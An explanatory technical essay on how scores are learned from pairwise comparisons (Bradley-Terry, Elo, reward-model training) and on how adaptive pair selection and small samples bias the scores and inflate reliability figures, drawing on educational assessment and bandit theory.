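# Biases in Adaptively Collected Pairwise Comparisons and in the Preferences Learned from Them

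## How are scores learned from pairwise judgments, and why are pairs chosen adaptively?

A pairwise comparison is a judgment that one of two things is better than the other. For example, a teacher might pick the stronger of two essays, or a website visitor might vote for the better of two chatbots' answers to the same question. One judgment reveals little, but a few thousand are enough to place every essay or chatbot on a common scale. Statisticians have built scales this way since the 1920s. Schools use the method to assess writing, under the name comparative judgement, and public leaderboards use it to rank language models. AI developers use it to train reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that further training can push the chatbot towards responses that people prefer.

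Pairwise judgment is appealing because people seem to be better at comparing items than at marking them. But the number of pairs grows quickly, since N items make N(N−1)/2 pairs. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a trial with 564 geography essays, which make 158,766 pairs. The 23 judges made 150 judgments each, about 3,450 in total, or 2% of the pairs. Someone or some program has to choose which pairs people see, and many systems choose adaptively, using the answers so far. This can distort the scores. So can adding new items during judging, judges favouring whichever item comes first, and judges disagreeing about what counts as good.

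### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual model goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and it took their names, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each item $i$ has a score $\lambda_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

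$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\lambda_i - \lambda_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)}}$$

The scores are on a logit scale, meaning that the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ equal the difference of their scores. Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored item a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same number to every score changes no probability, so analysts set the zero point by convention, usually by making the scores sum to zero.

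To estimate the scores, analysts look for the values that make the observed results most probable. Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and $m_{ij}$ the number of times anyone compared them. If the outcomes are independent, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\lambda) = \sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij} \log p_{ij}$$

Raising $\lambda_i$ a little increases $\log p_{ij}$ at the rate $1 - p_{ij}$ for every win over $j$, and lowers $\log p_{ji}$ at the rate $p_{ij}$ for every loss. At the maximum these effects cancel, which leaves one equation per item:

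$$w_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\, p_{ij}$$

Here $w_i$ is the item's total number of wins. The equation means that each item's observed wins equal the wins the fitted model predicts from that item's schedule of opponents. Statisticians call this the score equation, where "score" means the slope of the log-likelihood, not an item's score.

In an example with three items, A, B and C, and 17 comparisons, the strengths $e^{\lambda}$ that solve the three equations are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

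| Pair | Comparisons | Observed result | Fitted chance for the first item | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 5–1 | 0.67 | 4–2 |
| B and C | 6 | 5–1 | 0.67 | 4–2 |
| A and C | 5 | 3–2 | 0.80 | 4–1 |

A won 8 comparisons, B won 6 and C won 3, and the expected numbers of wins match these totals. The scores are the logarithms of the strengths, which are 0.69, 0 and −0.69. Zermelo's procedure finds the strengths by starting with equal values and repeatedly resetting each one to $w_i / \sum_j m_{ij}/(e^{\lambda_i} + e^{\lambda_j})$. The first pass gives 1.45, 1.00 and 0.55, and further passes converge to the 4 : 2 : 1 ratio.

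The fit does not match the individual rows of the table very well, since A beat B more often than it predicts and beat C less often. Results of exactly 4–2, 4–2 and 4–1 would have given the same scores, because for a fixed schedule the fit depends only on each item's total wins. Hamilton and colleagues go through a proof that Bradley-Terry is the only model of its type with this property. The property makes the model simple to fit and explain, but it also means that the scores can hide a pattern like the one in the table.

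The main alternative is an older model, proposed by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. It assumes that each item gives the judge an impression of quality that varies with normally distributed noise, and that the item with the stronger impression wins. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) treats the two as one model with a choice of curve, normal for Thurstone and logistic for Bradley and Terry. In one of its examples, 303 Viennese students chose between universities for a term abroad. Thurstone's model gives London a score of 0.98 and Paris 0.56, which implies that a student prefers London to Paris with probability 0.66. In practice the two curves usually give very similar fits, so the choice makes little difference to what follows.

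### Items that never lose

Suppose A had won all 11 of its comparisons. Its score equation would become $11 = 6p_{AB} + 5p_{AC}$, which holds only if both probabilities equal 1. No finite score satisfies this, so the likelihood keeps rising however high A's score goes. Similarly, the score of an item that loses every comparison goes to minus infinity.

Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite and unique scores exist if and only if, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this condition as strong connectivity of the graph of wins. It is stricter than having no unbeaten item. If ten good essays and ten poor ones each have wins and losses within their own group, but the good essay wins every comparison between the groups, then every essay has a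 mixed record and the gap between the groups' scores is still infinite. If the groups are never compared, the gap is unknown. For this reason, Cattelan points out that two separate taste tests of drinks can share a scale only if at least one drink appears in both.

Real exercises run into this constantly because they have many items and few judgments of each. The common fix is to add a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) describes the version most common in education, which by default moves each item's win total slightly towards half of its comparisons, so that 11 wins out of 11 count as 10.7. Other versions let every item draw, in effect, against an imaginary average opponent, or start from a prior belief that extreme scores are unlikely. All of them pull scores towards the middle, and the analyst chooses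 how strongly.

### Elo ratings

The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, does without a joint fit. After each comparison it moves the two ratings by a fixed step times the surprise in the result:

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\,(y - p_{ij}), \qquad R_j \leftarrow R_j - K\,(y - p_{ij})$$

where $y$ is 1 if $i$ won and 0 if it lost. With $K = 30$, a favourite with a two-thirds chance gains 10 points for a win and drops 20 for a defeat, and the opponent's rating moves by the same amount the other way. Elo ratings conventionally use a stretched scale, on which one logit equals $400/\ln 10$, or about 174 points; *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) is one recent paper that reports Bradley-Terry fits in these units. A's lead over B in the example is thus 120 Elo points, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. As the same paper warns, ratings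 from separate arenas cannot simply be subtracted from one another.

The update is closely related to the Bradley-Terry fit. For one comparison, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the first item's score is exactly $y - p_{ij}$, so each Elo update is one small step uphill on the likelihood of the latest result. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that the match is exact only for the logistic curve. (Elo's own book used the normal curve, for which the match is approximate.)

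Refitting all the data at once and updating after each result can still give different ratings. Suppose two items start with equal ratings, $K = 30$, and each wins one of two comparisons between them. The first winner gains 15 points, then loses 16.3 in the second comparison because it is now the slight favourite. The order of the results alone leaves it 2.6 points behind an opponent with the same record, whereas a refit gives them equal ratings. This is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Bradley-Terry fit whenever the full history is available. With a fixed step $K$, ratings also never settle completely, and reducing the step makes them less noisy but slower to adjust. When Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's ranking of men's football teams, the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not converged.

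Elo can still estimate scores well. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, Elo learns the scores at a rate competitive with the best known methods. Chess players also improve and decline, so it may be useful for a rating to gradually give old games less weight. An essay does not change while people are judging it, so the case for refitting seems much stronger there, because a refit treats every judgment alike, whatever its date.

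### Why near-even pairs teach most

Asking a judge to compare a brilliant essay with a dreadful one is close to a waste of time, since everybody knows what the answer will be. The model puts a number on this. The Fisher information in a comparison, meaning the amount by which it sharpens the estimate of the gap between two scores, is

$$I_{ij} = p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})$$

The information one comparison gives about the gap between two items' scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins. This is 0.25 when the items are evenly matched, 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time, and about 0.01 at 99%. With a hundred comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.20 logits for an evenly matched pair and 0.33 when one item wins 90% of the time. The 90% pair would need 278 comparisons to reach 0.20.

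So a good scheduler should show judges near-even pairs. But nobody knows which pairs are near-even until some results are in, so the scheduler has to use early results to choose later pairs, which is called adaptive pair selection.

Swiss pairing, which comes from chess tournaments, chooses pairs without estimated scores. The first round pairs items at random, and each later round pairs items whose numbers of wins so far are equal or as close as possible. After a few rounds, items tend to be paired with others of similar quality.

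Maximum-information schedulers re-estimate the scores as judging proceeds and look for the pairs likely to be most informative. The geography trial combined the two approaches. Whitehouse and Pollitt ran three Swiss rounds to get rough estimates, and from the fourth round the software picked pairs whose estimated scores were within a maximum distance of each other. More formal versions start from a probability distribution over the scores. Glickman and Jensen, in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, use Bayesian optimal design to choose pairs, in place of the ad hoc rules that tournaments tend to use. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, tested several rules of this sort on simulated data. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome recovered the ranking best at low to moderate noise. At the highest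 noise level, it was better to calculate one step ahead and choose the comparison expected to separate the scores most clearly, so there may be no single best rule.

A scheduler can also direct comparisons to items whose confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true values plausibly lie, are still too wide. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) defines an item's standing as its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. The algorithm compares each item with random opponents until its interval settles which group it belongs to, such as the top ten or the rest, and then stops drawing opponents for it. Earlier results therefore determine how often an item appears, but its opponents remain random. The method's guarantee does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. The method comes from the study of bandits,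 problems in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among machines with unknown payouts. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors vote between language models, has used a related idea to choose which pairs visitors vote on.

All these schemes save judgments, but they fit poorly with the standard theory, which, according to Fang and colleagues, assumes that the choice of which items to compare is independent of their strengths. A Swiss scheduler chooses pairs based on earlier results, and Jayasinghe and colleagues warn that this can bias the estimates.

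### From a table of scores to a reward model

The procedure so far produces a table with one score per item. This works when there are few items and many comparisons, as in one version of the Chatbot Arena data listed by Fang and colleagues, which has 136,000 comparisons among 53 models. A table fails for the data used to train a reward model. HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgments about how helpful and harmless chatbot responses are, has about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses. Each response appears about once, so nearly all of them have either won or lost every comparison they were in, and their scores would be plus or minus infinity.

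A reward model gets round this by computing the score from the text. A neural network $r$ takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number. Developers train it on triplets of a prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_k, y_k^+) - r(x_k, y_k^-)\big)$$

This loss is the negative Bradley-Terry log-likelihood averaged over the data, as set out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). The training steps resemble Elo updates. Each comparison raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's in proportion to how surprising the result was, but it does so by changing the network's weights rather than two entries in a table. The network applies what it learns to responses with similar features, so it can score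 a response that nobody has judged. For the same reason, a distorted judgment can shift the rewards of responses that were not in that comparison.

### Three meanings of "bias"

People use the word "bias" for at least three different faults in such scores, and the remedies have little in common.

Estimator bias is the gap between the average estimate, over many repetitions of the same data collection, and the true value. It exists even when the model is right, the judges are sound and the pairs are fixed in advance. Suppose an item beats its rival 70% of the time, a gap of 0.85 logits, and small samples show 50% and 90% equally often. The estimated gaps are then 0 and 2.20, which average 1.10. The logit curve bends upwards above one half, so overestimating the win rate raises the estimated gap more than an equal underestimate lowers it, and the fit tends to spread the items too far apart.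 Capping the scores causes the opposite error. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) shows that a cap somewhat looser than the true range makes the two errors largely cancel. With fixed pairs, more data also shrinks this bias.

More data does not fix misspecification, the case in which no set of scores reproduces the true preference probabilities. Suppose the observed rates in the three-item table were the truth: A beats B five times in six, B beats C five times in six, and A beats C three times in five. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two rates imply odds of 25 to 1 for A over C, while the true odds are 1.5 to 1. Even with a million comparisons, split among the pairs in the same proportions as in the table, the model would put A's chance of beating B at 0.67 when it is really 0.83. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit converges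 to the closest available match to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. The choice of pairs therefore affects the learned scores even when data is unlimited.

Judgments can be systematically biased even when the model describes them perfectly and there is plenty of data. Comparison removes differences in severity, because a harsh marker and a lenient one can still pick the same essay, but it doesn't remove a bias that judges share. If appearing first is worth an extra 0.3 logits and one essay always appears first, its score will end up about 0.3 logits too high. Shuffling the order corrects this, as does adding a term to the model like the one sports statisticians use for home advantage. But shuffling won't help if most judges are swayed by neat handwriting, and the scores will then partly reflect handwriting.

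## Why can adaptive pair selection bias the scores?

Adaptive pair selection can produce estimator bias even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and every judge is reliable. This is puzzling because the software returns the same scores for a given list of pairs and winners, whether a scheduler picked the pairs or someone drew them at random.

### The schedule drops out of the likelihood

Hamilton and Tawn show why by breaking the probability of a whole judging exercise into steps. Suppose the judging runs for $R$ rounds. Write $M_r$ for the pairs that meet in round $r$, and $C_r$ for the results of those comparisons. In time order, the probability of everything that happened is

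$$P(M_1)\; P(C_1 \mid M_1; \lambda)\; P(M_2 \mid C_1)\; P(C_2 \mid M_2; \lambda)\; P(M_3 \mid C_1, C_2) \cdots$$

Once two items meet, the chance of the observed result depends only on their scores, so each $P(C_r \mid M_r; \lambda)$ is a product of the familiar $p_{ij}$. The scheduler, on the other hand, doesn't know the true scores. It has the earlier results, and perhaps a random number generator, so the scores $\lambda$ appear nowhere in $P(M_r \mid C_1, \dots, C_{r-1})$. Grouping the terms gives

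$$P(\text{data}; \lambda) = \underbrace{\prod_{i \neq j} p_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}}}_{\text{results}} \;\times\; \underbrace{P(M_1) \prod_{r=2}^{R} P(M_r \mid C_1, \dots, C_{r-1})}_{\text{scheduling}}$$

The scheduling part doesn't depend on the scores, so it doesn't affect which scores make the data most probable. The logarithm of the results part is the ordinary Bradley-Terry log-likelihood.

The argument requires the scheduler to use no information about the items beyond the recorded results. If a teacher who had read the essays chose the pairs, her choices would carry additional information about the essays, and the scheduling part would depend on the scores.

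A similar puzzle arose in educational testing, where computerised adaptive tests choose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. The usual formulas, written for fixed tests, seemed to give the wrong probabilities for a pattern of answers. *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?* (Mislevy and Chang, 1998) resolved the paradox by adding notation for how the test selects its questions.

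### The same fit, but different data

An estimator's bias is its average error over many repetitions of the data collection, so it depends on both the estimate each possible data set gives and how often that data set occurs. The likelihood argument covers only the estimates, but the scheduler changes how often each data set occurs.

Hamilton and Tawn compare this to a well-known problem with stopping rules. Suppose someone flips a coin and gets tails, tails, heads. The maximum likelihood estimate of the chance of heads is 1/3, whether the plan was to flip three times or to stop at the first head. But over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the true value only under the first plan. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the average estimate under the second plan as $\mu \ln(1/\mu)/(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$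 is the true chance of heads. For a fair coin this is 0.69, because half of all runs end after one flip with an estimate of 1, and the estimates from longer runs aren't low enough to bring the average down to 0.5.

With pairs, the equivalent is that some patterns of results become more common. When two strong essays are compared, one has to win, and the winner then looks exceptional because it beat a strong essay. Enough comparisons between the two would show how close they are, but in a real exercise they may be compared only once. Hamilton and Tawn argue that adaptive scheduling makes such comparisons, and the extreme scores that result, more likely.

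Adaptive selection also affects error calculations. A random schedule contains no information about the scores (statisticians call it ancillary), so an analyst can treat it as fixed when working out the likely error. An adaptive schedule does contain information about the scores. After twenty Swiss rounds, a list of which essays met, without any results, would show roughly which ones are strong, since essays mostly meet others of similar strength. The schedule drops out of the likelihood because it adds nothing to what the results already show. But a bias correction or standard error that treats the schedule as fixed doesn't reflect how the scores would vary if the exercise were repeated, because both the results and the schedule would change.

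### When luck decides how much data arrives

The clearest theory of this effect comes from bandit problems, where an experimenter draws random rewards from several "arms". Let $\mu$ be an arm's true mean, $N$ the number of draws from it and $\hat\mu$ the average of those draws. Shin and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

The formula holds for any rule for choosing arms and any rule for stopping, as long as the decisions use only past data and the expected number of draws is finite. The proof computes the expected total reward in two ways. Every draw has expected value $\mu$, whatever led the experimenter to make it, so the expected total is $\mu\,\mathbb{E}[N]$. The total is also $\hat\mu N$, and by the definition of covariance $\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu N] = \mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]\,\mathbb{E}[N] + \operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu,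 N)$. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives the formula.

So if high results lead to more draws, the covariance is positive and the average is too low in expectation. For example, suppose an experimenter flips a fair coin once and flips it again only if the first flip is heads.

| Flips | Probability | Number of flips | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Head, tail | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
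| Head, head | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |

The expected share of heads is 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8, which is 1/8 too low. The formula gives the same difference. The expected number of flips is 3/2 and the expected number of heads is 3/4, so the covariance is 3/4 − (3/8 × 3/2) = 3/16, and dividing by 3/2 gives 1/8.

The flips themselves are fair. On average, 400 runs of this experiment produce 600 flips and 300 heads, exactly half. The bias comes from giving every run equal weight when the unlucky runs are shorter. A lucky first flip is averaged with a second one, while an unlucky first flip determines the run's result by itself.

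### Optimistic sampling, stopping and choosing

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the same thing happens with many bandit algorithms. Their theorem assumes that if the algorithm would pick an arm, it would still pick that arm if the arm's average so far were higher. It also assumes that when the algorithm passes over an arm, that arm's past rewards don't affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, every arm's average is either too low or correct in expectation. In their smallest example, the experimenter draws once from each of two arms that give 0 or 1, then draws again from whichever did better, with ties going to the first arm. The first arm's bias is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$. If the second arm always gives 1, the experimenter returns to the first arm only after a success. This is the coin experiment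 again, and the bias for a fair coin is −1/8.

The bias depends on how much one result can change which arms are sampled next. Nie and colleagues suggest that it is largest when an arm's rival is moderately ahead or behind. If the rival is far ahead or far behind, a bad draw does not change the arm's chance of being sampled again, and if the two are very close, it changes that chance only a little.

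The theorem covers only an arm that the analyst picked in advance, at a time set in advance. The paper's title omits these conditions, so an analyst might conclude that averages from adaptive experiments are always conservative. Shin and colleagues call this "unfortunately misleading for practitioners". They separate three ways in which a procedure can respond to data. For each, they ask what would happen if one of an arm's rewards had been higher and everything else had stayed the same.

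- **Optimistic sampling** means that the arm would get more draws, or at least no fewer. This makes its average too low. Most standard bandit algorithms sample this way.
- **Optimistic stopping** means that the experiment would end sooner, or at least no later. This makes the average too high, as with the coin that someone flips until it lands heads.
- **Optimistic choosing** means that the analyst would be more likely to report on that arm. This also makes the average too high. If ten arms all have a true mean of zero and the analyst draws once from each, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten draws will be about 1.5 on average.

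Each of these results assumes that the other two decisions don't depend on the data. When all three do, the biases act in different directions, and the net bias can be positive or negative. Shin and colleagues determined its direction for one popular algorithm, lil'UCB, which draws from the arm with the highest plausible mean, stops once one arm has had many more draws than the rest combined, and reports that arm as the best. The average reward for the reported arm is always too high in expectation. A higher reward makes an arm more likely to be reported, and it also lets the algorithm stop after fewer draws from that arm, which leaves less data to average out the luck. In their simulations with three arms, the bias was larger when the arms' means were further apart, because the algorithm then stopped sooner.

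The sign of the bias can also depend on which outcomes the analyst looks at. Suppose someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, but gives up after two flips. The expected share of heads is 5/8, which is too high by 1/8. But among the runs in which the person gave up, the share of heads is always 0, which is too low. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) gives a business example, in which a company tests prototypes and calls one promising once its average revenue crosses a threshold. The averages are too high over all outcomes, but too low for discarded prototypes. A manager who knew only about the overall bias might wrongly assume that the discarded prototypes are even worse than they look.

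### From arms to pairs

Unlike a bandit arm, an item in a comparison exercise has a chance of winning that depends on its opponent. Close matching therefore moves items' win rates towards one half, yet it spreads their fitted scores too far apart, with strong items scored too high and weak items too low.

Adaptive selection systematically changes win rates. An essay 2 logits above the average beats an average essay 88% of the time, but it beats an essay half a logit below itself only 62% of the time. If the scheduler matches essays closely, each wins about half its comparisons, and win rates become much less useful for identifying strong essays. Hamilton and Tawn point out that this weakens penalties based on the win rate. The Bradley-Terry fit accounts for close matching by using the opponents' scores. If an essay's opponents all had the same score, its own fitted score would be that score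 plus the log-odds of its win rate. Under close matching the log-odds are near zero, so most of the information about an essay's overall standing comes from its opponents' scores, which are themselves estimated from the same small set of judgments.

An example with four equally good essays shows how this pushes scores apart. In the first round, two essays win by luck and two lose. In the second round, a Swiss scheduler pairs the winners with each other and the losers with each other, while an alternative scheduler pairs each winner with the loser of the other match. The table gives the win totals under each pairing and the spread of the scores fitted with the common penalty that counts two wins out of two as 1.7.

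| Second round | Win totals after two rounds | Average standard deviation of fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Winners meet winners, losers meet losers (Swiss) | Always 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1.20 |
| Winners meet losers | 2, 1, 1, 0 half the time; 2, 2, 0, 0 a quarter; 1, 1, 1, 1 a quarter | 0.80 |
| Random, without repeats | An even mix of the rows above | 1.00 |

The true standard deviation is 0, so all of this spread is error, and Swiss pairing produces the most. When first-round winners meet losers, there is a one in four chance that both losers win and all four essays end up level. Swiss pairing rules this out because it skips these comparisons, which could have shown that the first-round results were luck. It also guarantees that one essay wins twice, the second time against another winner.

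If the essays do differ in quality, the strong ones win most of the early comparisons, so the extra spread tends to raise their scores and lower those of the weak ones. In the four-essay example, Swiss pairing makes small true differences look about 10% too large on average. Under random pairing, the penalty makes them look about 4% too small. Hamilton and Tawn also found scores pushed outward in simulated Swiss exercises with 100 items.

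The covariance formula helps to explain this if each pair, rather than each item, counts as an arm, since a given pair has a fixed probability of going either way. Suppose earlier results make one essay the favourite over another, and its true chance of winning is 70%. If it wins their first comparison, the scheduler doesn't repeat the pair, because it looks too uneven. If it loses, the pair looks close, so the scheduler repeats it once. The favourite's expected win rate in this pair is then 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.35), or about 0.81. Because only a loss leads to more data, the covariance between the win rate and the number of comparisons is negative, and the favourite's win rate is too high on average. An essay's overall win rate can therefore move towards one half because it meets better opponents, while its win rate against a particular opponent moves away from one half because of when the scheduler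 stops repeating that pair.

Other bandit results don't carry over as easily. The definitions of optimism depend on what would happen if one arm did better and everything else stayed the same, but an item can't win an extra comparison without another item losing it. Treating pairs as arms doesn't restore the result, because an extra win for the favourite reduces the number of repeats while an extra win for the underdog increases it. The conditions of Nie and colleagues' theorem also fail, because a comparison between A and B changes the fitted scores of every item that has met either of them, and so can change which opponent the scheduler picks for C.

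The fitted score also isn't an average. The 2020 results of Shin and colleagues extend to averages of any increasing function of an arm's rewards, but a Bradley-Terry score also depends on matches in which the item took no part, and there is usually no formula for it to analyse directly. The evidence that close matching pushes scores outwards therefore comes from simulations and small examples rather than a general theorem. The size of the effect probably varies a lot with the scheduler, the number of judgments and the penalty.

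Some of the theory does transfer. Heckel and colleagues' active ranking method compares each item with randomly chosen opponents, so the item's win rate in those comparisons estimates a fixed quantity and the covariance formula applies to it directly. The effect of optimistic choosing is even more general. If several scores are noisy but each is correct on average, the highest will be too high on average, however the analyst calculated them. Publishing only the best of several variants of a language model can therefore inflate its rating.

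### Bias without any adaptivity

Some of the bias in an exercise arises even when the pairs are fixed, so it should not all be attributed to adaptive scheduling. In *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, Wang, Shah and Ravi measure how quickly that part shrinks. They consider $d$ items, with every pair compared $k$ times, and assume that all the true scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. Without a cap on the estimates, the bias is undefined, because some estimates may be infinite.

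If the analyst caps the estimates at $\pm B$, the natural choice, the bias of the worst-affected item is at least of order $1/\sqrt{dk}$. If the analyst instead "stretches" the cap to any fixed value above $B$, the worst bias is at most of order $1/(dk)$, apart from a logarithmic factor. With four times as many comparisons per pair, the worst bias falls to about half with the cap at $\pm B$ and to about a quarter with the stretched cap.

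The difference comes from items at the edge of the range. Each item is in about $dk$ comparisons, so a typical error in its score is of order $1/\sqrt{dk}$. Under the tight cap, the score of an item whose true score is $B$ can only come out too low, so its errors can't cancel and the bias is about as large as a typical error. Under the looser cap, errors in both directions mostly cancel. The remaining bias comes from the curved relationship between win rates and scores. It is proportional to the square of a typical error, so it is much smaller.

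In a simulation with 25 items spaced evenly from −1 to 1 and five comparisons per pair, a cap of 2 removed much of the bias that the tight cap caused. The mean squared error shrinks at the same rate, $1/k$, under either cap, so reducing the bias this way sacrifices little or no accuracy. In practice nobody knows the true range, and the paper recommends setting the cap on the high side.

These rates apply when every pair of items is compared equally often. In most judging exercises, each item is compared with only a few others. The paper left the theory for such sparse data open, but the stretched cap also had the lower bias in its sparse-data simulation. Any effect of adaptive scheduling would be in addition to the bias described here.

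### What disappears with more data

More data does not necessarily remove the bias from adaptive sampling. Suppose the experimenter flips the fair coin a million more times after a head, but still stops after a tail. Half of the runs end with a share of heads very close to 1/2, and the other half end with 0. The expected share is about 1/4, which is further from the true value of 1/2 than the 3/8 from a single extra flip.

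Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) show in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* that an arm's average converges to its true mean if the number of draws from that arm grows without limit, but that growth in the *expected* number of draws is not enough. In one of their examples, the experimenter draws once from an arm with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, abandons it permanently if the result is extreme, and otherwise keeps drawing from it. If "extreme" means more than 1.96 away from zero, the expected number of draws keeps growing, but in one run in twenty the arm's average stays at that first extreme value. Nie and colleagues saw something similar in simulations, where a greedy algorithm sometimes abandoned the best arm after a bad start, and that arm's bias levelled off instead of going to zero. The bias quickly went to zero with lil'UCB, which returns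 to arms that it has not tried much.

Close matching need not cause lasting harm to the scores. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (Chang and Ying, 2009) studies a computerised test under the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the question as the opponent. The test starts with harder and harder questions until the candidate gets one wrong, or easier and easier ones until the candidate gets one right. It then matches each question's difficulty to the latest estimate of the candidate's ability. Chang and Ying prove that this estimate converges to the true ability, and that its variance after $n$ questions is close to $4/n$ for large $n$, which is the best any choice of questions could achieve under this model. After 100 questions the standard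 error is about 0.2 logits, the same as from 100 comparisons between evenly matched items.

They also show that adaptive selection can fail permanently. In a model where some questions separate strong and weak candidates more sharply than others, using ever sharper questions makes the ability estimate change less and less after each answer. The estimate can then stall more than one logit below the true ability, even if the candidate answers every later question correctly. Keeping the sharpness within fixed limits prevents this. The basic Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem because it treats every comparison as equally sharp.

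The result for the Rasch model assumes that the difficulty of every question is known in advance. In comparative judgement, the opponents' scores are also unknown, so an early mistake about one essay affects the estimates of the others. Jayasinghe and colleagues note that no one had proved convergence for the Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model under adaptive selection, and they provide a proof. It requires the scheduler to keep choosing some pairs at random, even if they look uninformative, so that every early judgement is eventually tested.

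If comparisons keep coming in this way and the Bradley-Terry model is right, the bias from adaptive selection should eventually disappear. But Hamilton and Tawn report that No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, normally asks schools for enough judgments to compare each essay 20 times, which may be far too few to rely on long-run results. If the model is wrong, even unlimited data won't remove the scheduler's influence, and that problem needs different remedies, such as inverse-probability weighting.

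## How large is the bias in studies of adaptive comparison?

Researchers in educational assessment have measured the bias by having examiners judge the same essays under adaptive and random pairing. In the most direct test, adaptive pairing gave scores about three times as spread out as the pooled data supported. It also gave a reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after correction. Adaptive pairing seems to have distorted the order of the essays much less.

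### What the reliability figure measures

The figure is scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of the variance in scores that is not measurement error. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, give the formula as

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

where $SD^2$ is the variance of the fitted scores and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. Researchers usually treat a value above 0.7 as acceptable and one above 0.9 as very high.

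Both terms in the SSR come from the fitted model, so stretched scores can raise it. Suppose the true scores of a set of essays have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, and the standard errors are 0.6. The fitted scores should then have a variance of 2.25 + 0.36 = 2.61, which gives an SSR of 0.86. If the fit stretches the scores to a standard deviation of 3 and the standard errors stay at 0.6, the SSR rises to 0.96, although the judges have supplied no more information.

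Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) point out in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* that the spread of the scores and the standard errors change together, because both depend on the same fitted scores. But adaptive pairing tends to keep the standard errors low, because they are smaller when pairs look even under the fitted model, and the scheduler picks pairs that do. Under random pairing, stretched scores make many pairs look lopsided, which raises the standard errors and offsets some of the inflation.

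The number of comparisons also limits how high the reliability can plausibly be. One comparison provides at most 0.25 units of information, so an essay compared 14 times has a standard error of at least about 0.53 logits. An SSR of 0.97 then requires a standard deviation of about 3 logits or more. At that spread, an essay one standard deviation above the average would beat an average essay at least 95% of the time, which is unlikely for a typical set of exam scripts.

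### High reliabilities, even from random data

Early trials produced very high reliability estimates. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes the first large trial, part of the e-scape project at Goldsmiths, University of London. In 2009, 28 judges made 3,416 judgements of 357 design and technology portfolios, or about 19 per portfolio. After four Swiss rounds, the software paired portfolios whose estimated scores were about 0.67 logits apart, which gives the higher-scoring portfolio odds of 2 to 1. Alastair Pollitt, who helped to develop the method, reported a standard deviation of almost 3 logits, an average uncertainty of 0.67 and a reliability of 0.95. The geography trial by Whitehouse and Pollitt reached a reliability of 0.97 with about 12 comparisons per essay.

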